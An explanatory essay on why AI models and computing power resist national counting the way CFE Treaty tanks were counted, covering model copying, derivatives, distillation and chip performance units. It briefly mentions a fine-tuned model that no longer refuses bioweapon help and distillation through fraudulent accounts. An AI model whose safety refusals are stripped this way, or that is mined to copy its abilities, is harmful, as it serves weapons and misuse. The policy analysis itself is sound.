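# Why computing power and AI models cannot be counted like tanks, and what can be counted instead

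## What makes a tank countable?

A national total is a single number for everything of one kind that a state holds, such as all its tanks or all its combat aircraft. Governments have long relied on these totals in arms control, where rival states agree to limit their weapons or at least to disclose them. Some researchers and officials would now like similar totals for artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the method would work for AI depends on why it worked for tanks, which was partly because of careful rules and partly because of what tanks are like.

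A total lets a government compare its forces with a neighbour's. If both sides accept the number, they can set a limit on it by treaty. If states report it every year, a build-up becomes visible. For example, the UK government statistics in *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) show that the number of tanks the United States declared in Europe rose from 61 to 108 in a year. That is still a small force, but anyone who read the tables could see the increase.

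### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

On 19 November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty. The Soviet Union had a large numerical advantage in conventional weapons in Europe. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023), the treaty was meant to stop either alliance from massing forces for a blitzkrieg. Counting weapons suits that aim well because an attack on that scale needs thousands of armoured vehicles in one region.

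The negotiators gave the two alliances equal ceilings in five categories of equipment. They also capped any single state's holdings at roughly a third of the combined total. The figures below come from the treaty text on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group.

| Category | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
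| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

These ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Smaller zones inside that area had tighter limits on ground equipment. In the innermost zone, which ran from the Low Countries through Germany to Poland and Hungary, each alliance could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units. The five categories had separate ceilings, so a state could not give up ten helicopters in exchange for ten more tanks.

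A ceiling on tanks also needs an agreed definition of a tank. The treaty definition starts with qualities that lawyers could dispute (heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and a high level of self-protection), then adds criteria that an inspector can measure. A battle tank runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 metric tonnes unladen, and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that turns through 360 degrees. New wheeled vehicles also count if they meet all the other criteria. The unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour, so a vehicle's classification does not depend on what it is carrying. A separate protocol lists the existing models by name, and a standing committee of the parties, the Joint Consultative Group, keeps the list up to date.

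Every such tank in the area counted, except that states could leave out those still in the factory, in historical collections, awaiting export or crossing the area within seven days. They could also leave out tanks used only for research, if this matched their normal practice. The official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 research tanks for years and then declared 500. The other parties could treat that as a breach.

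Every 15 December, each state sent the others its figures, valid for the coming 1 January. The reporting forms appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the official British copy. Besides totals, each state had to list its equipment by type and by unit, down to the regiment and sometimes below, with map coordinates to the nearest 10 seconds of arc, or about 300 metres from north to south. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more, the state had five days to tell the others.

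The other parties could then inspect what a state had declared. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, a state had to accept a number of inspections each year equal to 15 percent of its declared units and sites. The rate rose to 20 percent for the first 120 days after the treaty took effect and for the 120 days after the cuts were due, the periods when the other parties most wanted to check the figures. Inspectors could use some of these visits to search any other area of up to 65 square kilometres for undeclared tanks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, the host could refuse such a search but not a visit to a declared site. The parties also monitored each other by satellite and promised not to hide equipment from view.

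This worked for some years. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* credits the treaty with helping to destroy more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, though estimates start at 50,000, depending on the years included. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty too.

After 2007 Russia stopped the detailed reports and the inspections but offered, as a sign of good will, to keep sending its total national holdings. An inspector can visit a regiment and count its tanks, but cannot check a national total without knowing where the tanks are. The British statistics for 2016 treat the Russian data as unavailable.

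### The Soviet naval infantry

The counting rules ran into trouble on the day the treaty was signed, when the states exchanged their first figures. The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items inside the treaty area. The Soviet Union argued that the rules did not cover this equipment because it belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces and other bodies. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet high command had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to naval infantry and coastal defence. The transfer changed the divisions' place in the chain of command but left their vehicles the same. Marshal Dmitriy Yazov, the defence minister, maintained that their equipment might belong in some future treaty on naval forces.

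The other 21 signatories rejected the argument. James Woolsey, the US negotiator, told Yazov that the United States would accept it "over my dead body", and Washington held back ratification.

The two sides settled in June 1991, on terms set out in the official account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*. The Soviet Union promised in a legally binding statement to cut a further 933 tanks, exactly the number in its coastal defence units (813) and naval infantry (120), so that its whole force would fit under the treaty's ceilings. The rocket forces kept up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the count. Neither government gave up its reading of the rule. The drafters invented the phrase "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited the disputed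 tanks. The parties disagreed about which vehicles should be counted, but nobody denied that the vehicles existed or that the tanks among them were tanks.

### Six properties

Counting tanks makes sense because each tank is a separate object, has one holder at a time, is clearly military, and is similar enough to other tanks to be added to them. The total number also changes slowly, and tanks are kept where others can see them. Tanks don't meet any of these conditions perfectly.

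A tank is a separate object, so nobody can duplicate one overnight, and a fraction of one is useless. The second point came up in the 1991 settlement, which obliged the Soviet Union to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks within the treaty area. US lawyers noticed that half of 933 is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators replied that it was "absurd" to destroy half a tank, and agreed to 467.

A tank has one holder at a time, so a transfer between armies moves it from one total to the other without counting it twice. A tank can be stationed outside its holder's country, but it still counts toward the holder's total, as American tanks in Germany did. A 1999 revision of the treaty, which never came into force, would have addressed this with two sets of ceilings. According to the Arms Control Association, one would have limited each country's own equipment, and the other would have limited all ground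 equipment on its soil, whoever owned it.

A working tank has almost no civilian use, so inspectors did not have to determine what it was for. Other categories were harder. According to a Federation of American Scientists page on the negotiations, NATO wanted to count anything that could fly and deliver munitions, while the Eastern states wanted to classify aircraft by mission and exclude defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used as trainers. Some vehicles were also borderline. The Soviet MT-LB troop carrier no longer counted toward the limits once a workshop had removed the seats from one side and welded in ammunition racks.

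Treating all tanks as alike was always a convenient simplification. A Soviet T-55, designed in the 1950s, and a West German Leopard 2, from the late 1970s, each counted as one, though the Leopard was the more capable tank. Analysts have devised weighted scores to account for such differences. The negotiators could accept the simplification because both were tracked vehicles with a big gun, doing the same job in the same kind of formation.

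Tanks take a long time to build and then serve for decades, so a count that is right in January is usually still close in June. But political decisions can change a count quickly. By the Soviet Union's own figures, its tanks west of the Urals fell from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694 in November 1990. A count covers a particular area, so a state can change it by moving tanks across the boundary. The Soviet Union moved large quantities of equipment east of the Urals, where no ceiling applied. Hansard (1991) records Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, telling Parliament in March that this stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty" but a cause for concern.

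Tanks are hard to hide because they are large, and an army that keeps many of them needs depots, firing ranges and railway ramps. Even so, in late 1990 US officials were working with a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 items in the Soviet data, large enough to imply a hidden army. By January 1991, US intelligence had lowered its estimate of the gap to 2,000 or 3,000, a few percent of the roughly 64,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles that the Soviet Union had declared.

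### Chips, models and the cloud

It is less clear what to count for AI than for tanks. Modern AI is software that needs a great deal of hardware, and someone who wants a national total could try to count the software, the hardware, or the work the hardware does.

The software is the AI model, a program that has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots run on such models. A model's weights contain what it has learned. They are a file of numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

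Training is the computation that produces the weights. A language model's weights start out more or less random. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model produces answers all day for millions of people.

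An AI chip is a processor built to do this arithmetic efficiently. It performs thousands of multiplications and additions in parallel, whereas a general-purpose processor handles a wider variety of instructions but relatively few at a time. Training and inference consist almost entirely of these operations, and chips such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU can usually do both. A chip is a physical object, as a tank is, but it is much smaller and easier to move.

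People in the field use "compute" to mean either the capacity of hardware to calculate or the amount of calculation performed. Capacity is like the size of a tank fleet, while the amount performed is more like the distance the fleet drove last year. A country could have a large figure for one and a modest figure for the other.

Most AI chips used for large models are in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with heavy-duty power supplies, cooling and fast connections between the machines. The chips' owner may not be their user. In cloud rental, a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs the data centre and sells time on its chips, by the hour or under contracts that last for years. The customer sends work over the internet and gets the results back the same way. When the rental ends, the provider can rent the same chips to someone else, who may be in another country.

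## Can AI models be counted as holdings?

An AI model is a file, and files lack most of the properties that made tanks countable. Reporting models as a defence ministry reports submarines still seems natural, because two countries with identical chips can differ greatly in what their models can do.

### Copying

When one state gives another a model, both have a complete copy, so a model, unlike a tank, can be counted in two states' totals at once. If two states hold ten models each and eight of the ten are the same, their totals add up to 20, but they have only 12 different models between them. Finding the overlap requires comparing the two lists entry by entry.

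Copying is also fast. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, the published weights use 8 bits, or one byte, each, so the file is about 1 terabyte. A network link of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, would transfer those 8 trillion bits in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, the 2026 successor, comes to about 1.56 terabytes by the chip maker AMD's figures and would take about 21 minutes.

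A count of copies is therefore of very little use. A ministry with one copy on Monday could have a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday. If a treaty allowed each state 100 copies, a state could delete the surplus before an inspection and restore it afterwards from any copy it was allowed to keep. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that inspections of military software have a similar weakness, because a state could update the software after the inspectors leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile.

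Open-weight models cannot be counted as national holdings at all. Once a developer publishes the weights, every state with an internet connection can have the model within the hour, so every national total can rise by one at the same time. The developer cannot recall the file. Weights can also spread without the developer choosing to publish them. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of Meta's LLaMA, which leaked onto the message board 4chan despite the company's attempts to limit access.

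Download figures don't show how many copies of a model there are, because nobody knows how many of the downloaded files still exist. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, says its open-weight models passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small model, several years old, that helps software search through text. Much of this kind of traffic comes from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly, which inflates the count. Downloads can also understate the number of copies, since a company can download a model once and put it on a thousand servers.

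### What counts as one model?

Even a state that wanted to list its models honestly would have to decide what to list. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each of these checkpoints is a working model, a little different from the one before. After training, they or anyone else with the file can change it in several ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, for instance medical records or computer code, and produces a new set of weights.
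- An adapter is a small extra file that changes the model's behaviour. It does nothing without the original model.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and usually costs some accuracy.

Most of the public results end up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site held 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research. Many are rarely downloaded. theCUBE Research puts the share with fewer than 200 downloads at 85.6 percent, while a March review by Hugging Face (2026) put it at about half.

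Some entries are duplicates. One repository, named "aura-v1", contains a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* and a note that it is a duplicate of a Kimi K2 repository. Counting by name would count the same model twice. Counting by content would catch an exact duplicate, but anyone could avoid detection by changing a single weight, which would not noticeably change the model's answers.

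Alibaba's Qwen family shows how much a count of AI models depends on the counting rule. The figures below come from Alibaba, as cited by Rai, and from an August Hugging Face report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

| What the count includes | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Alibaba has released | August 2026 | more than 460 |
| Derivatives, by Hugging Face's count | March 2026 | more than 113,000 |
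| Every model with a Qwen tag | March 2026 | more than 200,000 |
| Derivatives, by Hugging Face's count | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Derivatives, by Alibaba's count | August 2026 | more than 300,000 |

The two August counts of derivatives appeared within about a day of each other, but one is twice the other. Both could be right, since they presumably use different criteria for which models belong to the family, and there is no natural criterion.

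The tank negotiators also had borderline cases, and handled them with an agreed list of vehicle types and a standing committee to update it. That worked because armies introduce a new tank every decade or two. By contrast, developers added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the report that Constellation Research quotes. Many come from people with no connection to Alibaba. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models before the models reach users.

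Counting only original models would leave out derivatives that could matter to a security official. In May 2026 Hugging Face added a filter that hides every fine-tuned version, adapter, merge and quantization. The filter makes the site easier to browse, but a committee using the same rule would exclude both a version fine-tuned to answer questions about train times and one that no longer refuses, as the original did, to help with a biological weapon.

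Researchers make good use of these figures. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, uses downloads and derivatives to track which developers' open models are gaining ground. A rough count is enough to measure popularity, but a national total has to measure what a state holds.

### Distillation

A state or company can also acquire much of what a model can do without obtaining the file that contains its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can do this with an ordinary customer account.

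Distillation is often uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic, a US developer, objected to others distilling its Claude models without permission, and accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match.

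In September 2026 the US government made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that six named companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

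The scale of what happened remains in dispute, and both sides have an interest in the answer. For counting, this matters less than the fact that both governments treat distillation as an established way to build a model. Suppose a company in state B distils a model owned by a company in state A. The original weights never leave their owner's servers, so A's total stays the same, while B's rises by one. The new model has different weights and perhaps a different size and design, and nothing in its file reliably shows where its abilities came from. It will often be weaker than the original, but it may still be good enough for the task that worried state A.

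### Which capabilities can a state use?

If a second copy of a model adds no new ability, and a different model may have the same abilities, the useful question is which capabilities a state has access to. For example, can it use a model that finds and exploits flaws in a well-defended computer network, or one that plans the steps for making a nerve agent? The answer for each capability is yes or no, and it is the same whether the state can use one such model or ten.

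A state can use an AI model without already holding its weights. It can download an open-weight model when it needs one, or pay to use a model that runs on someone else's servers. Paid access is easy to lose. Rai mentions that a brief ban in the summer of 2026 cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. A buyer abroad would have lost the capability from one day to the next, although the model had not changed.

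Recording only whether a model can do a task simplifies its performance. A model may succeed one time in ten, or only after a great deal of computation, so somebody has to set the minimum success rate and the maximum computation for a yes. The answers then form a checklist for each state. Adding up the ticks would not produce a meaningful total, for the same reason that the CFE Treaty did not add tanks to helicopters.

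Checking what another state says about its AI models is harder than counting its tanks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads. A file of model weights emits no comparable signal. An inspector who could run the model would learn more, but no test can show that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or a little fine-tuning may bring it out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for the companies that built them.

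This matters less for open-weight models. Any government can download and test them, and can assume that its rivals have too. The hard cases are the models that a state or company keeps to itself.

### Germs and encryption

Governments have tried before to control things that multiply easily. The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article gives no number for those quantities, and the convention has no table of ceilings like the one in the CFE Treaty.

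A numerical limit probably would not have worked, because bacteria reproduce and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial in days or weeks. A state that destroyed everything except one vial would have given up very little. Whether the convention prohibits an agent therefore depends on what the agent is and what it is for. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is similar. Lamberth and Scharre explain that it prohibits weapons designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power.

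A ban of this kind avoids the counting problem, but it relies on judgments about purpose. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without a working verification regime. It attributes this to the number of parties involved, the spread of research skills, and technology that has both civilian and military uses. The last problem is acute for AI models, since a bank or an army can use the same commercial model.

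Governments are also less willing to give up AI. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that have little military value, and they compare AI to electricity. They think a ban on all military AI is unworkable but see more hope for bans on particular uses. That seems broadly right. A treaty could forbid a narrow capability that most governments would rather nobody had, without needing a total count.

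Controls on software have worked less well. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The rules limited the strength of exported products, mainly through the length of their secret keys, but not the number of copies. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. MIT Press later published its source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

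Unlike the largest AI models, encryption programs were small and ran on any home computer, so anyone who obtained a copy could use it as fully as its author could.

### The cost of running a copy

To run a model at a useful speed, chips need its weights in their own fast memory. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters to produce each token, but the selection changes from one token to the next, so all of them have to be in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte of weights alone needs 13 chips.

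Thirteen chips would leave only 40 gigabytes free, and running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives the same figure for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same amount of memory.

A state with a million H100s could then run at most 1,000,000 ÷ 16 = 62,500 deployments of this model at once, and only if every chip were working and free. It could store far more copies, but the extra ones would sit unused on disks.

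A state with the same model but just 16 H100s would also answer yes to every question about what the model can do, but the first state can use the model to do 62,500 times as much work. That difference may not matter for writing one piece of malicious code, but it matters a great deal for searching every important program in the world for flaws.

Lamberth and Scharre were more pessimistic about hardware in 2023. They argued that compute is an effective point of control during training but a much weaker one afterwards, because running a finished model takes comparatively little. This is true of gaining access to a model. Two servers are within reach of a medium-sized company, and smaller models need far less. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, according to theCUBE Research, and many of these can run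 on a laptop. A count of AI chips will miss models run that way. But the argument doesn't apply to running a large model many thousands of times at once, which takes a stock of chips that few states have.

The figure of 62,500 running copies is too easy to change to serve as the national total in place of a count of stored copies. One deployment can serve many users, so it does not correspond to one worker or one conversation. In a test that vLLM describes, 16 H200s, a successor to the H100 with more memory, handled 16 requests together in 47 seconds. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

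Larger deployments can also be more efficient. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running the model across 128 H200s, which lets the system process more requests together and frees memory on each chip. If a state arranged a million chips in groups of 128, it would have about 7,800 deployments instead of 62,500 and could well get more work out of the same chips.

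Quantization, by contrast, lets a model run on fewer chips. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of 8 H200s for a later version of the model with 4-bit weights, while the 8-bit Kimi K2 needs 16. A state that switched to the later version could run twice as many deployments on the same chips.

The state still has a million chips after all of these changes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while compute is physical, so others can measure it and restrict access to it. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and a state that wants twice as many chips has to buy or build them.

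Chips differ from one another much more than tanks do. AMD reports running Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold the model's file.

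## In what unit can unlike chips be added together?

Counting AI chips can be badly misleading. According to *AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled because the mix had shifted to faster chips. Chinese customers had earlier bought nearly twice that number of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy US export rules, and got about a ninth of the TPUs' total rated speed.

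AI chips differ from one another by more than the T-55 and the Leopard 2, which the CFE negotiators could count as one tank each. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to add up every AI chip available to China. It counts a typical chip from Alibaba's T-Head division as 0.15 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so one B200 equals about 17 of the T-Head chips. To add the two together, somebody has to choose a common unit.

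### Rated speed

The usual units are based on a chip's rated speed, which is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer says it can perform. The rated speed depends on how many bits each number has. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit number but takes up twice the memory, and most AI chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. An H100, for example, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

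US export controls deal with this by multiplying the two. The result is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = rated speed (in trillions of operations per second) × bit length

For an H100 this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or 989 × 16 = 15,824. The small difference comes from rounding. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the rules use the highest. A short-lived US rule of 2025 set caps for whole countries in TPP.

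Researchers more often use H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it believes the major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. It also uses only "dense" speeds. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Mixing the two kinds of figure would count some chips double.

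TPP and H100e give the same ranking for most chips because speed usually halves when the bit length doubles. A chip's H100e is its TPP divided by 15,832.

A treaty could use either unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one that would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In TPP, that limit is 16 × 15,824 = 253,184, and an inspector would check a cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips. Suppose a company has 8 H100s and 50 H20s in one room. An H20 is rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The room's total is 8 × 15,824 + 50 × 2,368 = 244,992, which is allowed, but four more H20s would put it over the limit.

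Rated speed suits this treaty because its main aim is to limit training. The draft would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years to reach that limit. The draft starts to require approval at 10^22 operations, which the same cluster could perform in about a week.

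### A million and a half H20s

In October 2023 the US government tightened its limits on the speed of chips sold to China. One new threshold was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its memory, which is larger and faster than the H100's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. The estimate is less precise than its seven digits suggest. ChinaTalk took it from Epoch AI, which often doesn't round its estimates.

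By rated speed, these chips come to

1,495,352 × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 224,000 H100e.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory, gives a very different answer. The H20 reads about 4.0 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip profiles from a semiconductor research firm, gives 3.35 for the H100. By bandwidth, the same chips are worth

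1,495,352 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1,785,000 H100s.

The second answer is eight times the first. Both are correct, because some work is limited by how fast a chip does arithmetic and other work by how fast its memory supplies data.

The model Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters, at one byte each, to produce a token. The hardware has to read them all from memory and perform about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. In practice many chips share the work, but the proportions are the same as if one chip did it all. An H100 would spend 9.6 milliseconds on the reading and 0.03 on the arithmetic, and an H20 would spend 8.0 and 0.2. A chip can do both at once, so the total time depends on the slower task, which is reading, and the H20 finishes first.

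During training, by contrast, the system processes many tokens together, so it can use each weight for thousands of multiplications every time it reads that weight from memory. Arithmetic, rather than memory, then limits the speed, and the H20 is about 15 percent as fast as the H100. The figure of 224,000 is therefore better for estimating how large a model China could train on these chips.

Much inference lies between the two. A company that serves many customers handles their requests in batches and produces one token for each request every time it reads the weights. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once each reading produces about 37 tokens on an H20, or about 295 on an H100. The table applies this simple model to the Chinese purchases.

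| Kind of work | One H20, in H100s | 1,495,352 H20s, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training, limited by arithmetic | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Inference, 100 tokens per reading | 0.44 | 661,000 |
| Inference, up to 37 tokens per reading | 1.19 | 1,785,000 |

The model leaves out the stored data about the earlier text of each conversation, which a language model also has to read while it writes. Requests usually cannot share that data, which tends to favour the H20. But the model also leaves out the input stage, when a language model processes the user's text many tokens at a time. That stage depends on arithmetic much as training does. ChinaTalk calls the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100" for inference, which seems right for long answers in small batches but is doubtful for a service that mostly processes long documents.

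The H20 also shows that when a government sets a limit in a particular unit, chip designers have an incentive to maximise whatever the unit leaves out. Under the draft treaty, a company could keep either 16 H100s or 106 H20s outside monitored facilities. At 16 chips per copy of Kimi K2, the H100s could run one copy and the H20s could run six. This may not trouble Scher and colleagues, who want to preserve the use of existing AI, but it would matter a good deal in a treaty meant to limit how much hacking or surveillance a state can do with the models it already has. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20 and for other chips that match its memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips.

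### Memory bandwidth as a national total

Memory bandwidth can be added up the same way as rated speed. Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's shipments of each chip by that chip's bandwidth and got a world total of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

A total in memory bandwidth takes more guesswork than a total in H100e. The H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same processor but different memory, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes from memory per second. Each chip counts as one H100e, so the number of each that Nvidia sold makes a large difference to the bandwidth total but none to the total in H100e. Nvidia's financial reports combine the two, so Epoch AI had to estimate the split from six scraps of public evidence, including a remark that the first H200 went to OpenAI in March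 2024.

The world's total computing power is about the same whether chips are added up by memory bandwidth or by rated speed. The bandwidth total equals that of 20 to 22 million H100s, and ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100e for all chips by rated speed. Both figures seem to date from around the start of 2026. The choice of unit matters much more for China, the country whose total American officials most want to know. The H20s that China bought account for about 1 percent of the world's rated speed but 8 or 9 percent of its memory bandwidth. Differences in memory speed average out across the world's chips, but not across China's, because its suppliers had to design around an export rule.

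### The Inference Performance Index

A chip with fast arithmetic and plenty of memory bandwidth can still be slow if it has to wait for other chips. Large models run on many chips at once, which constantly exchange intermediate results over the links between them. H100e doesn't account for the speed of these links. In 2022 the US government restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in a year, and ChinaTalk's total counts them as about 116,000 H100e, with no reduction for the slower links.

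In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a measure that takes memory and links into account (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how much agentic inference a chip can do, meaning the work of running AI models that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. At each step, the model goes back to a growing record of its work so far. According to SemiAnalysis, this is hard on the hardware because long records fill the chips' memory, and because most of the record stays the same between steps, so an efficient system stores its earlier results and moves them quickly to whichever chip needs them.

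The index estimates how each chip would perform on the same agentic work and expresses the result as a multiple of the performance of the GB300, a recent Nvidia chip. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a trade-off that any such measure must account for. A system that serves more requests at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. In a test published by the industry group MLCommons, a rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or about 161 for each user. The rack's capacity therefore depends on how long its users are willing to wait.

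According to Nexithon Technologies, the index makes a GB300 worth about 25 H100s for agentic work, but by rated 8-bit speed it is worth only 2.5. Part of the gap comes from how the chips are linked. The GB300 comes in racks that closely connect 72 chips, while the B300, which uses the same generation of silicon, comes in groups of eight. The larger group gives each chip about 1.9 times the capacity. An inspector who knew the model and number of chips in a building would therefore still need to know how they were wired to estimate their capacity.

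A difference of this size can reverse a comparison between two countries. Suppose state A has a million H100s and state B has 100,000 GB300s. By rated speed, A has 1,000,000 H100e and B has 250,000, so A is ahead by four to one. By the index, A's chips are equivalent to 40,000 GB300s, so B is ahead by two and a half to one. The first comparison is more useful for judging which state could train the larger model, and the second for judging which could run more agents.

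The two measures also give different rates of growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales estimates and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The average unit of rated compute therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, largely because newer chips made up more of the stock.

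The factor of 25 comes from a model of how chips behave, so measured results are a useful check. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a twentyfold gain over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, on a benchmark of agent work. The benchmark and the index use different tasks, so the agreement is only rough, but it makes a figure far above 2.5 more plausible.

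The index has a serious drawback as a unit for a treaty because it depends on what a typical agent does. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents differ substantially in how much arithmetic they need for each byte of memory or bandwidth. An agent that operates a computer makes different demands from a chatbot. If the typical agent changed, every chip's score would change, and a state could go over a limit without buying anything.

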